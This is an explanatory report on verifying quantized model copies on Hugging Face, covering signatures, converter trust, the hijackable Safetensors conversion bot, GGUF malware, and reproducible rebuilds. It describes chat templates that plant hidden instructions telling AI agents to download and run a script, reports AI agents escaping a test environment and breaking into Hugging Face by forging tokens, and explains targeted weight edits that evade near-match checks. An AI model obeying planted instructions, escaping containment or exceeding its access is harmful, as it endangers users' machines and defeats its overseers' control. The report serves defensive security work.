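*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) contains the only broad count of signing on Hugging Face. It found signed commits (recorded sets of changes to a repository) in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21 percent. Only two verified organizations had any repositories with signed commits. There doesn't seem to be a newer count, or any count of signatures made with OMS.

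Hugging Face puts a "verified" mark beside signed commits. A signature made with the uploader's own key shows that whoever holds the key made the commit. It also covers large weight files indirectly, because the commit contains each file's SHA-256 hash. It gives no information about how the files were converted.

The "verified" mark is easy to misread. In August 2026, the page for gguf-org's *gguf.cpp* showed it next to a commit named "Update README.md". The mark applied to that edit of the description, not the whole repository. Hugging Face uses that name by default for edits made in the browser, where users don't normally sign with their own key, so the site presumably signed the commit for the account. If so, the mark means only that somebody with access to the account made the edit.

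Hugging Face verifies organizations' accounts, which helps users tell a company's real account from an imitation. More than 30 percent of Fortune 500 companies have verified accounts, according to Hugging Face. But a verified company can still upload a bad conversion of somebody else's model.

Neither mark is a signature on a finished model. The page for ggml-org's copy of Qwen3-32B lists the license, the base model, the file sizes and the month's downloads, but has no entry for a model signature.

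Ollama uses SHA-256 hashes, called digests, to catch damaged downloads. When a user requests a model by name, Ollama's registry sends a list of the model's parts, such as the weights, the chat template and the settings, with a digest for each. The app downloads the parts, hashes them and compares the results with the listed digests.

However, the list and the files come from the same registry, so if Ollama's staff or an intruder replaced a model's weights and updated the list, the new file would pass the check. The same model name can also lead to different digests at different times. A digest doesn't identify the converter, the source weights or the settings. It is mainly useful to outsiders for searching for the same hash elsewhere, which could expose duplicates like the Phi-3.5-mini copies that Patodiya found under unrelated names.

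### When a converter stops

In 2023, many people got quantized models from a single volunteer known as TheBloke, who published thousands of repositories. TheBloke stopped uploading in early 2024 without publicly handing the work over to anyone. The existing files stayed online, and other converters, including bartowski and mradermacher, supplied copies of newer models.

Users who wanted the latest models could therefore switch to someone else quickly. Most attention goes to new models anyway. Hugging Face puts the average period of engagement with an open model at about six weeks. TheBloke's old files were more of a problem because they lack the metadata field that identifies the tokenizer's splitting rule, which llama.cpp added a few months after TheBloke stopped. Some of these files may therefore split text wrongly. Anyone can publish a repaired copy under another name, but people who follow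 an old link will still get the old file.

Signatures wouldn't have solved this. If TheBloke had signed every file, the signatures would still be valid, but nobody would be there to revoke the signature on a file that turned out to be faulty. Users who trusted TheBloke would also have had to decide which newer converters to trust, with no statement from TheBloke to guide them.

An organization can outlast any one member, but more people can change its files. According to Jiang and colleagues, in 2023 any member with write permission in a Hugging Face organization could modify every model the organization owned. A signature in the organization's name would be only as reliable as the least careful member who could use the signing identity.

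The ggml-org account belongs to the llama.cpp developers, who are now part of Hugging Face. Willison treats the move as an acquisition. According to gihyo.jp's *llama.cpp開発を牽引してきたggml.aiがHugging Faceに合流* (2026), the projects will remain open source and community-led, the developers will keep maintaining them, and Hugging Face will provide long-term resources. Users can also expect quantized copies of new models sooner. With a company paying the developers, ggml-org is less likely to stop publishing as TheBloke did. But it would be a weak choice to vouch for the output of Hugging Face's own conversion service, because the company would be checking its own work.

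### How many signers a user would have to know

If every converter signed, software would need to recognize 61 identities to cover the 198 repositories in Liu and Tsai's survey. An app could easily ship with that list, but somebody would have to decide who belongs on it and update it when an account changes hands. Few users could judge 61 accounts themselves, especially since some belong to volunteers with pseudonyms. Somebody who gets all their models from LM Studio Community would need to recognize only one account. Because downloads are concentrated, signatures from a handful of large converters would probably reach a large share of users, but they would add little for people who rely on small converters.

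If publishers issued the copies, users would need to know only one identity for each publisher. The publishers would have to supply enough copies, though. Most of the roughly 28,000 conversions of Qwen's models have few users, so Qwen's 54 repositories don't have to replace them all. But a publisher that offered only three or four sizes of each model wouldn't satisfy everyone who now chooses among the 26 sizes bartowski offers.

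If nobody vouched for the copies, users wouldn't have to recognize any signers, but they would still have to choose a converter, perhaps from a list of 135 versions, or convert the model themselves.

Two or three organizations could act as witnesses and check copies from all 61 accounts. Users would then need to recognize only those organizations, even if the number of converters grew. Most of the burden would fall on the converters, who would have to record details that none of the 198 repositories now provides in full.

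## Attacks on converters and malicious copies

Security researchers have shown that they could take over a service that converts models, and criminals have uploaded malware disguised as an ordinary converted copy. In July 2026, an intruder got into Hugging Face's own systems. The four answers would have helped in some of these cases, but would have had no effect or even done harm in others.

### A bot that ran what it converted

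Hugging Face's Safetensors bot converts model files from the older PyTorch format, and it has to open each file to do so. Any code hidden in the file will then run on the bot's machine unless safeguards prevent it.

The security company Trail of Bits reported in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) that the library's conversion script opened PyTorch files without restrictions. An attacker could upload a malicious model to Hugging Face and get the site to convert it. The reviewers considered this attack easy but left its severity "undetermined" because they didn't know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its site. They advised the developers to warn users and, in the longer term, to open files in a restricted mode or delete the script.

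The research group EleutherAI had commissioned the review with Hugging Face and Stability AI. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* announced the results and used them to argue for a wider switch to the format. That was reasonable, since this finding was about the converter and not the files it produces. But a wider switch also meant that the converter would be used more.

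In February 2024, the security company HiddenLayer showed that the attack worked on the hosted service. According to HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, the script by then warned people who ran it on their own computers, but the hosted version still opened files in the unsafe way. The researchers submitted a specially prepared model, and their code ran inside the service and contacted an outside server. The code could also have read the bot's access token, a password-like string that lets the bot act under its own name.

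HiddenLayer didn't take the token and tested a lasting takeover only on a replica of the service. It concluded that an attacker could have proposed changes to any repository on the site under the bot's name, or altered every model that passed through the service. The attacker could also have stolen the tokens of users who asked the service to convert a private model.

Repository owners had good reason to trust the bot, which belonged to Hugging Face and offered them a security improvement. It had made 42,657 contributions, and Google and Microsoft had both accepted some of them. The owners of one Google image model, which had 3.8 million downloads in a month, had accepted only one proposal, the bot's. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in that model.

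HiddenLayer told Hugging Face about the problem before publishing, so that the company could shut the service down or add safeguards, but didn't report whether Hugging Face did either. A few months later, Hugging Face detected unauthorized access to secrets in Spaces, the app-hosting platform where the bot ran. Gülen (2024) reported that the company revoked the compromised tokens. It also put Spaces secrets under a key management service and abolished tokens belonging to whole organizations, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*. These measures make stored secrets harder to steal. They help less against code already running inside a converter, because the converter needs its token to work.

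### If the bot had signed its output

Suppose the bot had also signed every file it converted. If the signing key had been on the same machine as the token, an attacker could have copied the key and used it to sign any file on any machine until Hugging Face noticed and told users to stop accepting the key. Keeping the key on a separate machine would have prevented the theft, but that machine would still have signed whatever the converter sent it, including altered models.

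Cleaning up afterwards would also be difficult. HiddenLayer asked whether anyone had compromised the service before its test. If Hugging Face could date the break-in, users could keep trusting earlier signatures and reject later ones. Otherwise, every file the bot had ever signed would be suspect.

A signing service therefore concentrates risk in one key. If 61 converters each sign their own files, a stolen key exposes only one converter's files. A volunteer's login is probably easier to steal than a key that a company guards properly, so separate signing would fail more often but expose fewer files each time. For a service as widely trusted as this bot, a large failure seems harder to measure and repair.

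A witness could have exposed altered weights quite easily in this case. Converting from PyTorch to Safetensors doesn't require rounding, so the numbers in the two files should be identical, whatever compiler or processor the converter used. The witness has to open the risky PyTorch file to compare them, and should do so in the restricted mode that Dahlgren and colleagues recommended.

The publisher's signature could have made matters worse. When Google accepted the bot's proposal, it added a file it hadn't made to its own repository. If Google had then signed the whole folder, its signature would have covered that file too. An official copy is more trustworthy than a third party's only if the publisher made or checked it.

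People who convert models themselves don't depend on the bot, but they take on the same risk. If they run the script on an untrusted PyTorch file, any malicious code in the file runs on their own computer.

### Malware in five GGUF repositories

Two accounts uploaded malicious GGUF files to Hugging Face in 2026. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) describes how the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November. Of these, 226,310 held GGUF files, according to Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. The scan found five harmful repositories with 2,428 downloads between them. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) breaks the downloads down as follows:

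| Account | What the name promised | Downloads by 27 November | What the file did |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Mir2k | A Qwen3.5-9B model with its refusals removed | 1,488 | Hid a Windows program and asked the user to run it |
| Mir2k | An uncensored Inkling-2-Mini | 458 | The same |
| timdedid | Three uncensored Qwen models | 482 | Told AI agents to download and run a script |

The two Mir2k files looked like GGUF copies of other people's models. Each had a program attached after the last tensor, where llama.cpp and similar engines don't read, so the model worked normally. The program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and watch the screen and webcam.

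Mir2k uploaded the files with harmless chat templates on 22 and 24 November, then replaced the templates on 26 November. The new templates contained instructions for the model to begin every answer with a command that would unpack and start the hidden program. The user had to run the command, not just load the model, for the computer to be infected.

The attack in the timdedid files was in the chat template, not in a hidden program. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the template added a fake system instruction that didn't appear in the chat window. The instruction told any agent with access to the computer's command line to download a script and run it. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that nobody knows what the script did, because Malspark couldn't get a copy. Researchers had already shown in the laboratory that chat templates can hide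 instructions, but Düzgün's report shows attackers using the method on a public hub.

The download figures add up, but the "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title is an overstatement. Düzgün notes in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and Cornelißen adds that the number of infected computers is unknown. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k file before 26 November got the hidden program without the template that would prompt them to run it.

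The five repositories were still online on 27 November. Hugging Face disabled them soon afterwards, and Cornelißen confirmed on 29 November that all five were unavailable. That day, Ollama still offered a timdedid model, and its page showed 173 downloads. Cornelißen requested Ollama's list of the model's parts, without downloading the model, and found a SHA-256 digest that matched the digest of a harmful file in Malspark's analysis. If hubs shared the digests of files they had disabled, Ollama could have found this copy automatically.

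### What would have exposed the GGUF files

A signature from the uploader would have made little difference. Mir2k was a new account that had also set up twelve empty repositories named after expected future models, such as Qwen4-27B. On a hub that automatically signs uploads, both the harmless template and the malicious one would have had valid signatures. An app that accepted only well-known signers would have blocked both accounts, but also every honest volunteer who had just started.

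A rebuild would have exposed the Mir2k files from the first upload, days before the templates changed, because they contained an extra 11 megabytes of program that an honest conversion wouldn't add. But the witness would have needed the full-precision weights of the modified model, and the attacker had no reason to point to them. The timdedid files are harder to catch this way because the harm is in the template, which the converter supplies, so somebody also has to read the template or compare it with the publisher's.

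Software could catch the hidden program with much less work by checking for extra data at the end of the file. A GGUF file lists where each tensor begins and how large it is, so software can work out where the file should end. Dahlgren and colleagues found in 2023 that Safetensors files could also carry extra data at the end, and Düzgün reports that the Safetensors loader now refuses such files. If llama.cpp did the same, it would protect users without requiring them to know about signatures or rebuilds.

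Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, looks for leftover data and suspicious templates, and can write a clean file with the same weights. The clean file would need a new signature. The tool first appeared on 27 November. Cornelißen hadn't tested it, and advises people to read its code before using it.

Official quantizations probably wouldn't have reached the people who downloaded these models, because all five repositories advertised versions without the usual refusals, which publishers are unlikely to offer. There is plenty of demand for such versions. Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels of this kind in July, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Anyone who wants one has to trust whoever edited the weights, and usually whoever converted them as well. People who convert the edited weights themselves still have to trust the editor.

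### Fakes that borrow a publisher's name

Some attackers don't supply a working copy. In May 2026, an account named Open-OSS copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours.

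HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated that number. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under a related account that used nearly the same script. Five of them had "GGUF" in their names, so people looking for a converted copy were among the targets.

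In *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, Antipov (2026) describes a similar wave of fakes in October, including supposed Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency. One of the most popular fakes contained no model.

The publisher's signature would help most against this kind of attack. Open-OSS couldn't have signed as OpenAI, so an app that expected OpenAI's identity would have rejected the repository. But the app would need to know which identity to expect and reject valid signatures from anyone else. A general "signed" mark would have made the fake more convincing. It would probably have appeared next to the inflated download count, which already gave users a false reason to trust the repository.

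A rebuild wouldn't have helped much, because the harm was in a script, not a converted model. Even a faithful GGUF file can sit in a folder with a malicious program. People who download only the GGUF file through an app such as LM Studio avoid that danger, but those who follow the page's instructions are exposed to it.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

An attacker who controls the hub could alter copies from many converters at once. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

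According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, an intruder gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models. It also checked its own software packages and found them clean.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gave more detail on 27 July. The agents had obtained a key for signing identity tokens, the short-lived passes that prove who is making a request. The key didn't sign model files. The agents used it to make valid tokens of their own, as noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains. They also gained permission to change source code through a GitHub app, as trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) confirms. Hugging Face's review found no unauthorized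 code changes, and its published packages matched their expected digests.

These findings don't rule out a more harmful attack by the same route. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the absence of an unauthorized package doesn't mean the intruder had no write access. The datasets the agents reached held solutions to cybersecurity tests, so the agents may have had no reason to change models. noze also notes that no outside investigator had confirmed Hugging Face's account.

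Re-signing is most useful after an intrusion like this one, as long as the converter keeps the signing key away from the hub. Users of unsigned copies have to rely on Hugging Face's statement that it found no tampering. The company could check its packages because it knew which digests to expect. If another organization kept a record of model hashes, outsiders could check converted copies the same way.

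If the hub signs on its users' behalf, much of this protection disappears, because an attacker who could forge the hub's login tokens might be able to sign as any user. The key taken in July may not have allowed this, but a hub that wants to sign models should keep the keys for its login system well away from machines that process strangers' files. The July intrusion began when one such machine processed a malicious dataset.

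The same danger applies to official quantizations on the hub unless the publisher signs them elsewhere. People who convert models themselves also need the publisher's signature, because their source weights usually come from the same hub.

### How reassuring the low counts are

Five harmful repositories among 226,310 with GGUF files is about one in 45,000. Most people who download a popular model will never come across one. But Malspark's figure covers only what was online on one day, and hubs remove many fakes before anyone counts them.

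Two days before the scan, the security company JFrog found another set of fake models, which an AI agent had built to steal credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day. If harmful GGUF repositories typically stay online for a week, five online at any one time would imply about 260 new ones a year. This is only a rough illustration, because nobody has measured how long they usually stay online.

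Scans also detect only the problems they are designed to check for. Malspark checked for suspicious templates and hidden data. One of JFrog's fakes had no weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. According to Cornelißen, the hub's malware scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, which excludes most GGUF files people use for everyday work. The Q4_K_M copy of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, is more than twice that size.

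None of the reported attacks involved altered weights. Criminals who want passwords have easier methods and may see no reason to build a backdoor into a model. These scans would also miss a backdoor if there were one. Anyone checking for one would have to compare the file with an honest conversion, which is difficult because two honest converters rarely produce identical files. The lack of reported cases is therefore good evidence that weight tampering isn't a common way to spread malware, but it does little to show that nobody does it.

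The scans would also miss source weights that an attacker has designed to misbehave only after quantization.

The known malicious copies came from little-known accounts and reached far fewer people than the large converters do. If a malicious file replaced Unsloth's Qwen3.8 files and people downloaded it at the same rate, it would pass 2,428 downloads in under four minutes. A takeover of a large converter may be unlikely, but it could do more damage than hundreds of fakes like Mir2k's. The largest converters therefore have the most reason to keep their signing keys separate from their hub accounts, and witnesses with limited time should check their files first.

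## Rebuilding a quantized copy to check it

Anyone who doubts a quantized copy can try to rebuild it. A byte-for-byte match shows that the published file is a faithful copy, even if a stranger made it. Liu and Tsai tried this with files from popular Hugging Face repositories and succeeded with most of them, but only after working out settings missing from the model cards.

### Quantization as a function

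Liu and Tsai write quantization as a function:

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

Q is the finished file and T is the quantizer. The inputs are:

- W, the full-precision weights
- θ, the recipe
- C, the importance matrix, if the converter used one
- M, the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata
- E, the build environment

If the first four inputs always lead to the same Q, an honest conversion can produce only one file, and checking a copy means comparing two hashes. If Q also depends on E, two honest people can get different files from the same four inputs. A mismatch might then come from tampering or just from a different compiler.

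A match is conclusive even if whoever repeated the conversion had to guess the build environment, because a tampered file won't match an honest rebuild by chance.

In most of these experiments, W was a full-precision GGUF file that the converter had made from the publisher's release, so the rebuilds skipped the first step of the conversion. Liu and Tsai tested that step on one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They downloaded Qwen's own files, ran the named version of the conversion script on a different machine, and reproduced the converter's full-precision file bit for bit. A newer version of the script produced the same weights but different metadata. To connect a copy to the publisher's signature, a rebuilder has to repeat both steps.

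### What it took to rebuild eight Qwen files

The main trial used four repositories by bartowski, who discloses more than most converters. Each repository has a full-precision GGUF file, the importance matrix and a model card that names the llama.cpp release. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild two files from each repository, one in Q4_K_M and one in Q8_0, a simpler 8-bit format. They compared the rebuilt files with the published ones tensor by tensor. They left out the metadata because the quantizer includes the importance matrix's file path on the converter's disk.

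They first used only what they could get from the model card: the release, the published importance matrix and llama.cpp's standard preset for the named format. Of the eight files, only the Q8_0 copy of the 7B model matched, and none of the four Q4_K_M files did.

They then added the recipe, and on ARM machines they also changed one compiler setting. The table shows how many tensors matched the published file in each rebuild. "x86" is the processor type in most PCs, and "ARM" here is an Apple M4.

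| File | Tensors | x86, model card only | x86, with recipe | ARM, with recipe | ARM, with recipe and compiler setting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | 441 | 252 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | 170 | 141 | 141 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
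| Qwen3.5-2B Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-4B Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |

With both additions, seven of the eight files matched completely on x86 and five on ARM.

The recipe was missing because "Q4_K_M" on a model card doesn't fully describe what the converter did. In the three Qwen3.5 models, bartowski had kept some tensors at 32 bits and raised others to 5, 6 or 8 bits, which the standard preset doesn't do. In each file, between 75 and 100 tensors differed in format from the preset. For the smallest model, Liu and Tsai then rebuilt all 23 quantization types that bartowski offers. They matched none of them using only the type's name, and all 23 using the recipe.

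The same thing happened with IBM's granite-4.2-3b, which bartowski quantized with a newer llama.cpp release. A rebuild from the model card alone matched 263 of 363 tensors, and a rebuild with the recipe matched all 363. For this model, bartowski had given extra bits to the attention tensors, so a rebuilder couldn't have reused the Qwen3.5 recipe.

A rebuilder can recover the recipe without asking the converter, since a GGUF file lists the number format of every tensor. gguf-clone's *Create optimized quants by using similar GGUFs as templates* describes a tool that infers these choices from one published file so that users can apply them to another. Copying the recipe from the suspect file limits what a dishonest converter can hide, because a recipe only sets how precisely the quantizer stores each tensor. A converter could still degrade the model, for instance by storing a sensitive tensor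 in 2 bits, and the rebuild would match.

So someone who reads the recipe from the file and guesses the environment can already check at least three of the 198 popular files in the disclosure census. Liu and Tsai haven't measured how many more can be checked this way.

### The files that didn't match

Each of the two smallest Q8_0 files failed on ARM because of a single tensor. Some blocks in that tensor contain only zeros. To quantize such a block, the software divides zero by zero, and the two processor types turn the result into different codes. The scale is also zero, so every code restores to zero and the model behaves identically, but a strict byte comparison still fails. Either the rebuilder needs to know which processor type the converter used, or the quantizer needs a fixed rule for blocks of zeros.

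The attempt to rebuild the Q4_K_M copy of the 7B model failed more seriously. bartowski made that copy with an older llama.cpp release, b3772, which tailors the quantizing code to the processor it is compiled on. Liu and Tsai tried six combinations of compiler, processor and settings, and the best one matched 170 of 339 tensors. They saw the same pattern with the 1.5B model, which bartowski had quantized with the same release. Four honest rebuilds produced three different files, none of which matched the published one.

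These two files may be genuine, but the result would look the same if somebody had tampered with them. Also, bartowski may no longer know exactly which machine and compiler settings produced them.

### Why two honest machines disagree

The compiler setting in the table controls how a processor multiplies and adds. To calculate the error for each candidate scale, the quantizer repeatedly multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Some processors can do both in one instruction, called a fused multiply-add, which rounds once, after the addition. Separate instructions round twice, after the multiplication and again after the addition. Replacing separate instructions with fused ones is called floating-point contraction.

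Suppose a processor keeps only three significant digits. The running total is 0.504 and the next product is 1.23 × 1.05, which is exactly 1.2915.

- With separate instructions, 1.2915 rounds to 1.29. Adding 0.504 gives 1.794, which rounds to 1.79.
- With a fused instruction, 1.2915 + 0.504 gives 1.7955, which rounds to 1.80.

If the best scale so far has an error of 1.80, the quantizer with separate instructions switches to the new scale and the one with fused instructions keeps the old scale.

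Real processors keep about seven digits in this calculation, so the rounding matters only when two scales are nearly tied. But a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model has about 1.1 billion weights in Q4_K, or about 34 million blocks, so some near ties are inevitable.

To isolate the cause, Liu and Tsai quantized this model on the Apple machine and on a Linux PC, without an importance matrix. They used four formats and built the quantizer both with its default settings and with contraction off. Each of the 16 combinations gave the same file ten times in a row, so the process isn't random. But the default builds gave different files on the two machines for every format except Q8_0, which doesn't search for scales in this way. With contraction off on both machines, all four formats matched.

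The default builds differ because recent llama.cpp releases compile this code for a basic x86 processor, which has no fused instruction, while ARM processors have one and the clang compiler uses it by default. The compiler's version can also matter. *Compiler floating-point operation optimizations causing non-BE behaviour*, a bug report from the mobile phone standards body 3GPP, notes that Apple's version of clang began contracting by default at version 14. The developers noticed this when output that should have stayed bit-exact changed. They suggested turning contraction off or building for x86 instead, and Liu and Tsai's rebuilds worked under either condition.

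Builds of ordinary software also differ between machines, but often because of timestamps or folder names, which a checker can strip out before comparing. That doesn't help with quantized copies, because in Liu and Tsai's comparison the metadata was identical and all the differences were in the weights. The share of differing bytes also grew as they moved from a 1.5B model to 7B and 14B models.

### Turning contraction off

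The compiler flag `-ffp-contract=off` makes the quantizer use separate instructions everywhere. Liu and Tsai measured its effect on quality using perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts the next word fragment in a text. Their 1.5B model scored 10.744 without the flag and 10.750 with it, an increase of 0.06 percent. The difference has a standard error of 0.005, so it could easily be chance. They tested only one model, one format and one text. Still, the flag only changes the choice between scales that are almost equally good, so a large loss elsewhere would be surprising.

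Pull request 25353, a proposed change to llama.cpp, would apply the flag to the source file that contains the scale search. The GitHub user theadamdanielsson opened it in July 2026, and it was still open in September. The overview in ggml-org's *Release v1.0.0*, for the November release of the library that contains this code, doesn't mention the flag, so it's unclear whether the maintainers have adopted the change. Without the change, converters who use Apple computers have to know about the flag and set it themselves.

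The same developer wrote ggufpacker, a tool that packages everything needed to repeat a quantization. According to Liu and Tsai, it also publishes attestations that different machines derived identical files from the package, and it runs these checks on public test servers. It therefore already does much of what a rebuilder would do, but only for files packed with it.

Its results on older files agree with the trial. ggufpacker can exactly reproduce Q8_0 files that converters made before the fix, but most files from that period in Q4_K and related formats need an additional file of corrections, and ggufpacker can't attest to copies that need one. This limit is sensible, because a file of corrections can turn a faithful rebuild into any other file, including one with a backdoor.

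### Why the importance matrix has to come with the file

Liu and Tsai used bartowski's published importance matrix in all of these rebuilds. A more sceptical rebuilder would want to recompute the matrix from the sample text. Liu and Tsai tried this with the stated llama.cpp release for the 0.8B model, whose card links to the text.

The new matrix had the same 186 entries as the published one, and the counts of word fragments agreed. The importance values didn't match exactly in any entry, though they typically differed by only about one part in 18,000. But when Liu and Tsai quantized the model with their own matrix, 141 of the 335 tensors came out differently.

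Turning contraction off made no difference to the matrix. The order of addition is a more likely cause. When rounding to three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total becomes 1.01. Computing an importance matrix takes a very large number of additions, and different processors group them differently. Liu and Tsai got different matrices on their two machines, and neither matched the published one. They suspect that bartowski's software added the numbers in a way they didn't test. Many converters compute the matrix on a graphics card, where the grouping can change with the card and the batch size.

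The converter therefore has to publish the matrix itself and include its hash in any signed statement. Unsloth and bartowski already publish their matrices, so they are missing only the hash.

Recomputing the matrix could still be a rough check on whether the converter made it as claimed. If a matrix made as claimed differs from a recomputed one by about one part in 18,000, a difference of 10 percent would suggest that the converter used another text or edited the values. Nobody seems to have tested this check against an attacker, who might need only small changes.

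### What a near match lets through

Rebuilds can differ slightly even without tampering, so a rebuilder might accept any file that is close enough. Liu and Tsai measured how much tampering this would allow in the 1.5B model.

They measured each weight's change in standard deviations of the weights in its tensor. Between the two Apple builds, with and without contraction, 0.22 percent of the weights changed, typically by 0.014. When a cheat moves a weight to the neighbouring code, the weight typically changes by 0.27, roughly twenty times as much. A rebuilder could therefore count only the weights that changed by more than 0.1.

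Honest files also contain some changes of that size. How many depends on which environments the rebuilder is comparing:

| What the rebuilder knows | Random one-step edits that can go unnoticed |
|---|---:|
| The environment, and can reproduce it | 0 |
| The environment, but can't reproduce it | about 200,000 |
| Only that it was one of several environments | about 2 million |

The last figure comes from the least similar honest pair, in which 0.19 percent of the weights, or about 2 million out of 1.1 billion, differed by more than 0.1. A lower limit would flag honest files. The limit would be even higher if the rebuilder had to allow for more environments than the five pairs Liu and Tsai used to set it.

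A second test looks for the largest change in the model. In honestly made files, it never exceeded 2.36 standard deviations. Moving one code as far as possible always produced a larger change than that, so the test would catch a cheat who made a few very large edits.

An attacker who knows the tests can choose edits that pass both, such as edits in blocks with small scales, where even a full step is a small change. Liu and Tsai found about 4.7 million weights where a one-step edit would pass unnoticed. They also multiplied the main scales in every Q4_K tensor by the same factor. A 0.5 percent increase passed all the tests and made perplexity 0.29 percent worse, while a 2 percent increase ruined the model and was easy to detect. Broad changes like these seem to be noticeable when they are large enough to do harm.

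Changes aimed at a particular answer are more dangerous. This is how Liu and Tsai got their model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The model has a table with a row of numbers for each word fragment. To score a possible next fragment, it multiplies each number in that fragment's row by the matching number in its current internal state and adds up the products. A row has over a thousand numbers, so nudging each one in the direction that raises its product produces many small increases that add up. The row is in a 6-bit format with small steps, so 95.5 percent of the possible one-step edits are under the limit of 0.1. Together, the permitted edits can raise a fragment's score by about 4, which makes it about 55 times as likely relative to any other fragment, enough to promote a plausible wrong answer but not an absurd one.

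This attack makes near matches unsuitable as a security check, though they can still help an honest converter find a mistake. An exact comparison catches even a single edited weight.

### Checking only part of a file

The rebuilder could save computation by recomputing a random sample of the file instead of the whole thing. The converter would publish a fingerprint of every superblock (a group of 256 weights), and the rebuilder would pick some superblocks at random, quantize their weights again and compare the fingerprints.

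Suppose the file has N superblocks and a cheat has altered m of them. One random pick misses the altered ones with probability 1 − m/N. If the rebuilder makes k independent picks, all of them miss with probability (1 − m/N)^k. The chance of catching the cheat is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − m/N)^k

To find the number of picks for a 95 percent chance, set P to 0.95 and solve for k:

k = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m/N) ≈ 3N/m

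A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million superblocks. If the cheat altered 100 of them, the altered fraction m/N is 0.0000037, and the rebuilder needs about 810,000 picks, or 3 percent of the file. If the cheat altered 2 million, 39 picks are enough.

Sampling is therefore very good at finding widespread changes and poor at finding the targeted ones that do the most harm. The row in the "hot" example has 1,536 numbers, which fill six superblocks. A rebuilder would have to recompute about 39 percent of the file for a 95 percent chance of checking at least one of the six. If only one superblock were altered, they would have to recompute 95 percent of the file for the same chance.

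Rebuilding only some of the superblocks also saves less downloading than it seems to. To prove that a superblock belongs to the published file, the converter has to send about 25 hashes with it, or 800 bytes. For 810,000 superblocks, that comes to about 0.65 gigabytes. The rebuilder also needs the matching full-precision weights and must verify that they are genuine. The publisher's signature covers each large file as a whole, so checking it requires downloading all 14 gigabytes. The rebuilder then has everything needed to repeat the whole conversion, which Liu and Tsai recommend.

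### A signed manifest and a public log

Liu and Tsai propose a scheme in which most users never have to rebuild anything.

1. The converter publishes the copy with a signed manifest of the inputs.
2. Independent rebuilders repeat the conversion from the manifest.
3. Each rebuilder signs the result, match or mismatch, and adds it to a transparency log.
4. The user's software looks up the file in the log before running it.

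For a GGUF copy, the manifest needs to contain:

- the hashes of the source weights and of the full-precision GGUF file, with the version of the conversion script
- the number format of every tensor, and any other quantizer options
- the hash of the importance matrix and a link to it
- the hashes of the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata
- the llama.cpp release, the contraction setting and the processor type
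- the hash of the finished copy

The quantization options matter too. The manual page for Debian Linux's version of *llama-quantize* lists one that quantizes an already quantized file, and warns that this can severely reduce quality. A manifest that left this option out would make the copy appear to come straight from the full-precision weights.

Debian's package could also make it easy to use the same environment. If the converter and the rebuilder install the same version on the same type of processor, they run the same program and don't need to agree on a compiler.

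The quantizer could write most of the manifest automatically, but a converter who uses modified software would also have to publish the code. For example, Unsloth describes new quantization techniques. If one of them changes how the quantizer sets scales, a rebuilder needs the modified program as well as the manifest.

Rebuilders should compare whole files. Liu and Tsai's tensor-by-tensor comparison was right for finding out why rebuilds fail, but it would have missed the malicious GGUF files found in November 2026, because their harmful content was outside the tensors. The obstacle to comparing whole files is that the metadata includes the importance matrix's path. The converter can leave the path out, or the rebuilder can use the same one. Rebuilders should also report any difference from the publisher's chat template.

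If the conversion gives the same result on every machine, users need only one honest rebuilder to expose an altered copy. A dishonest rebuilder could report a false mismatch to damage a converter's reputation, but anyone else can settle the dispute by running the conversion again. The log prevents the converter from quietly removing a bad result.

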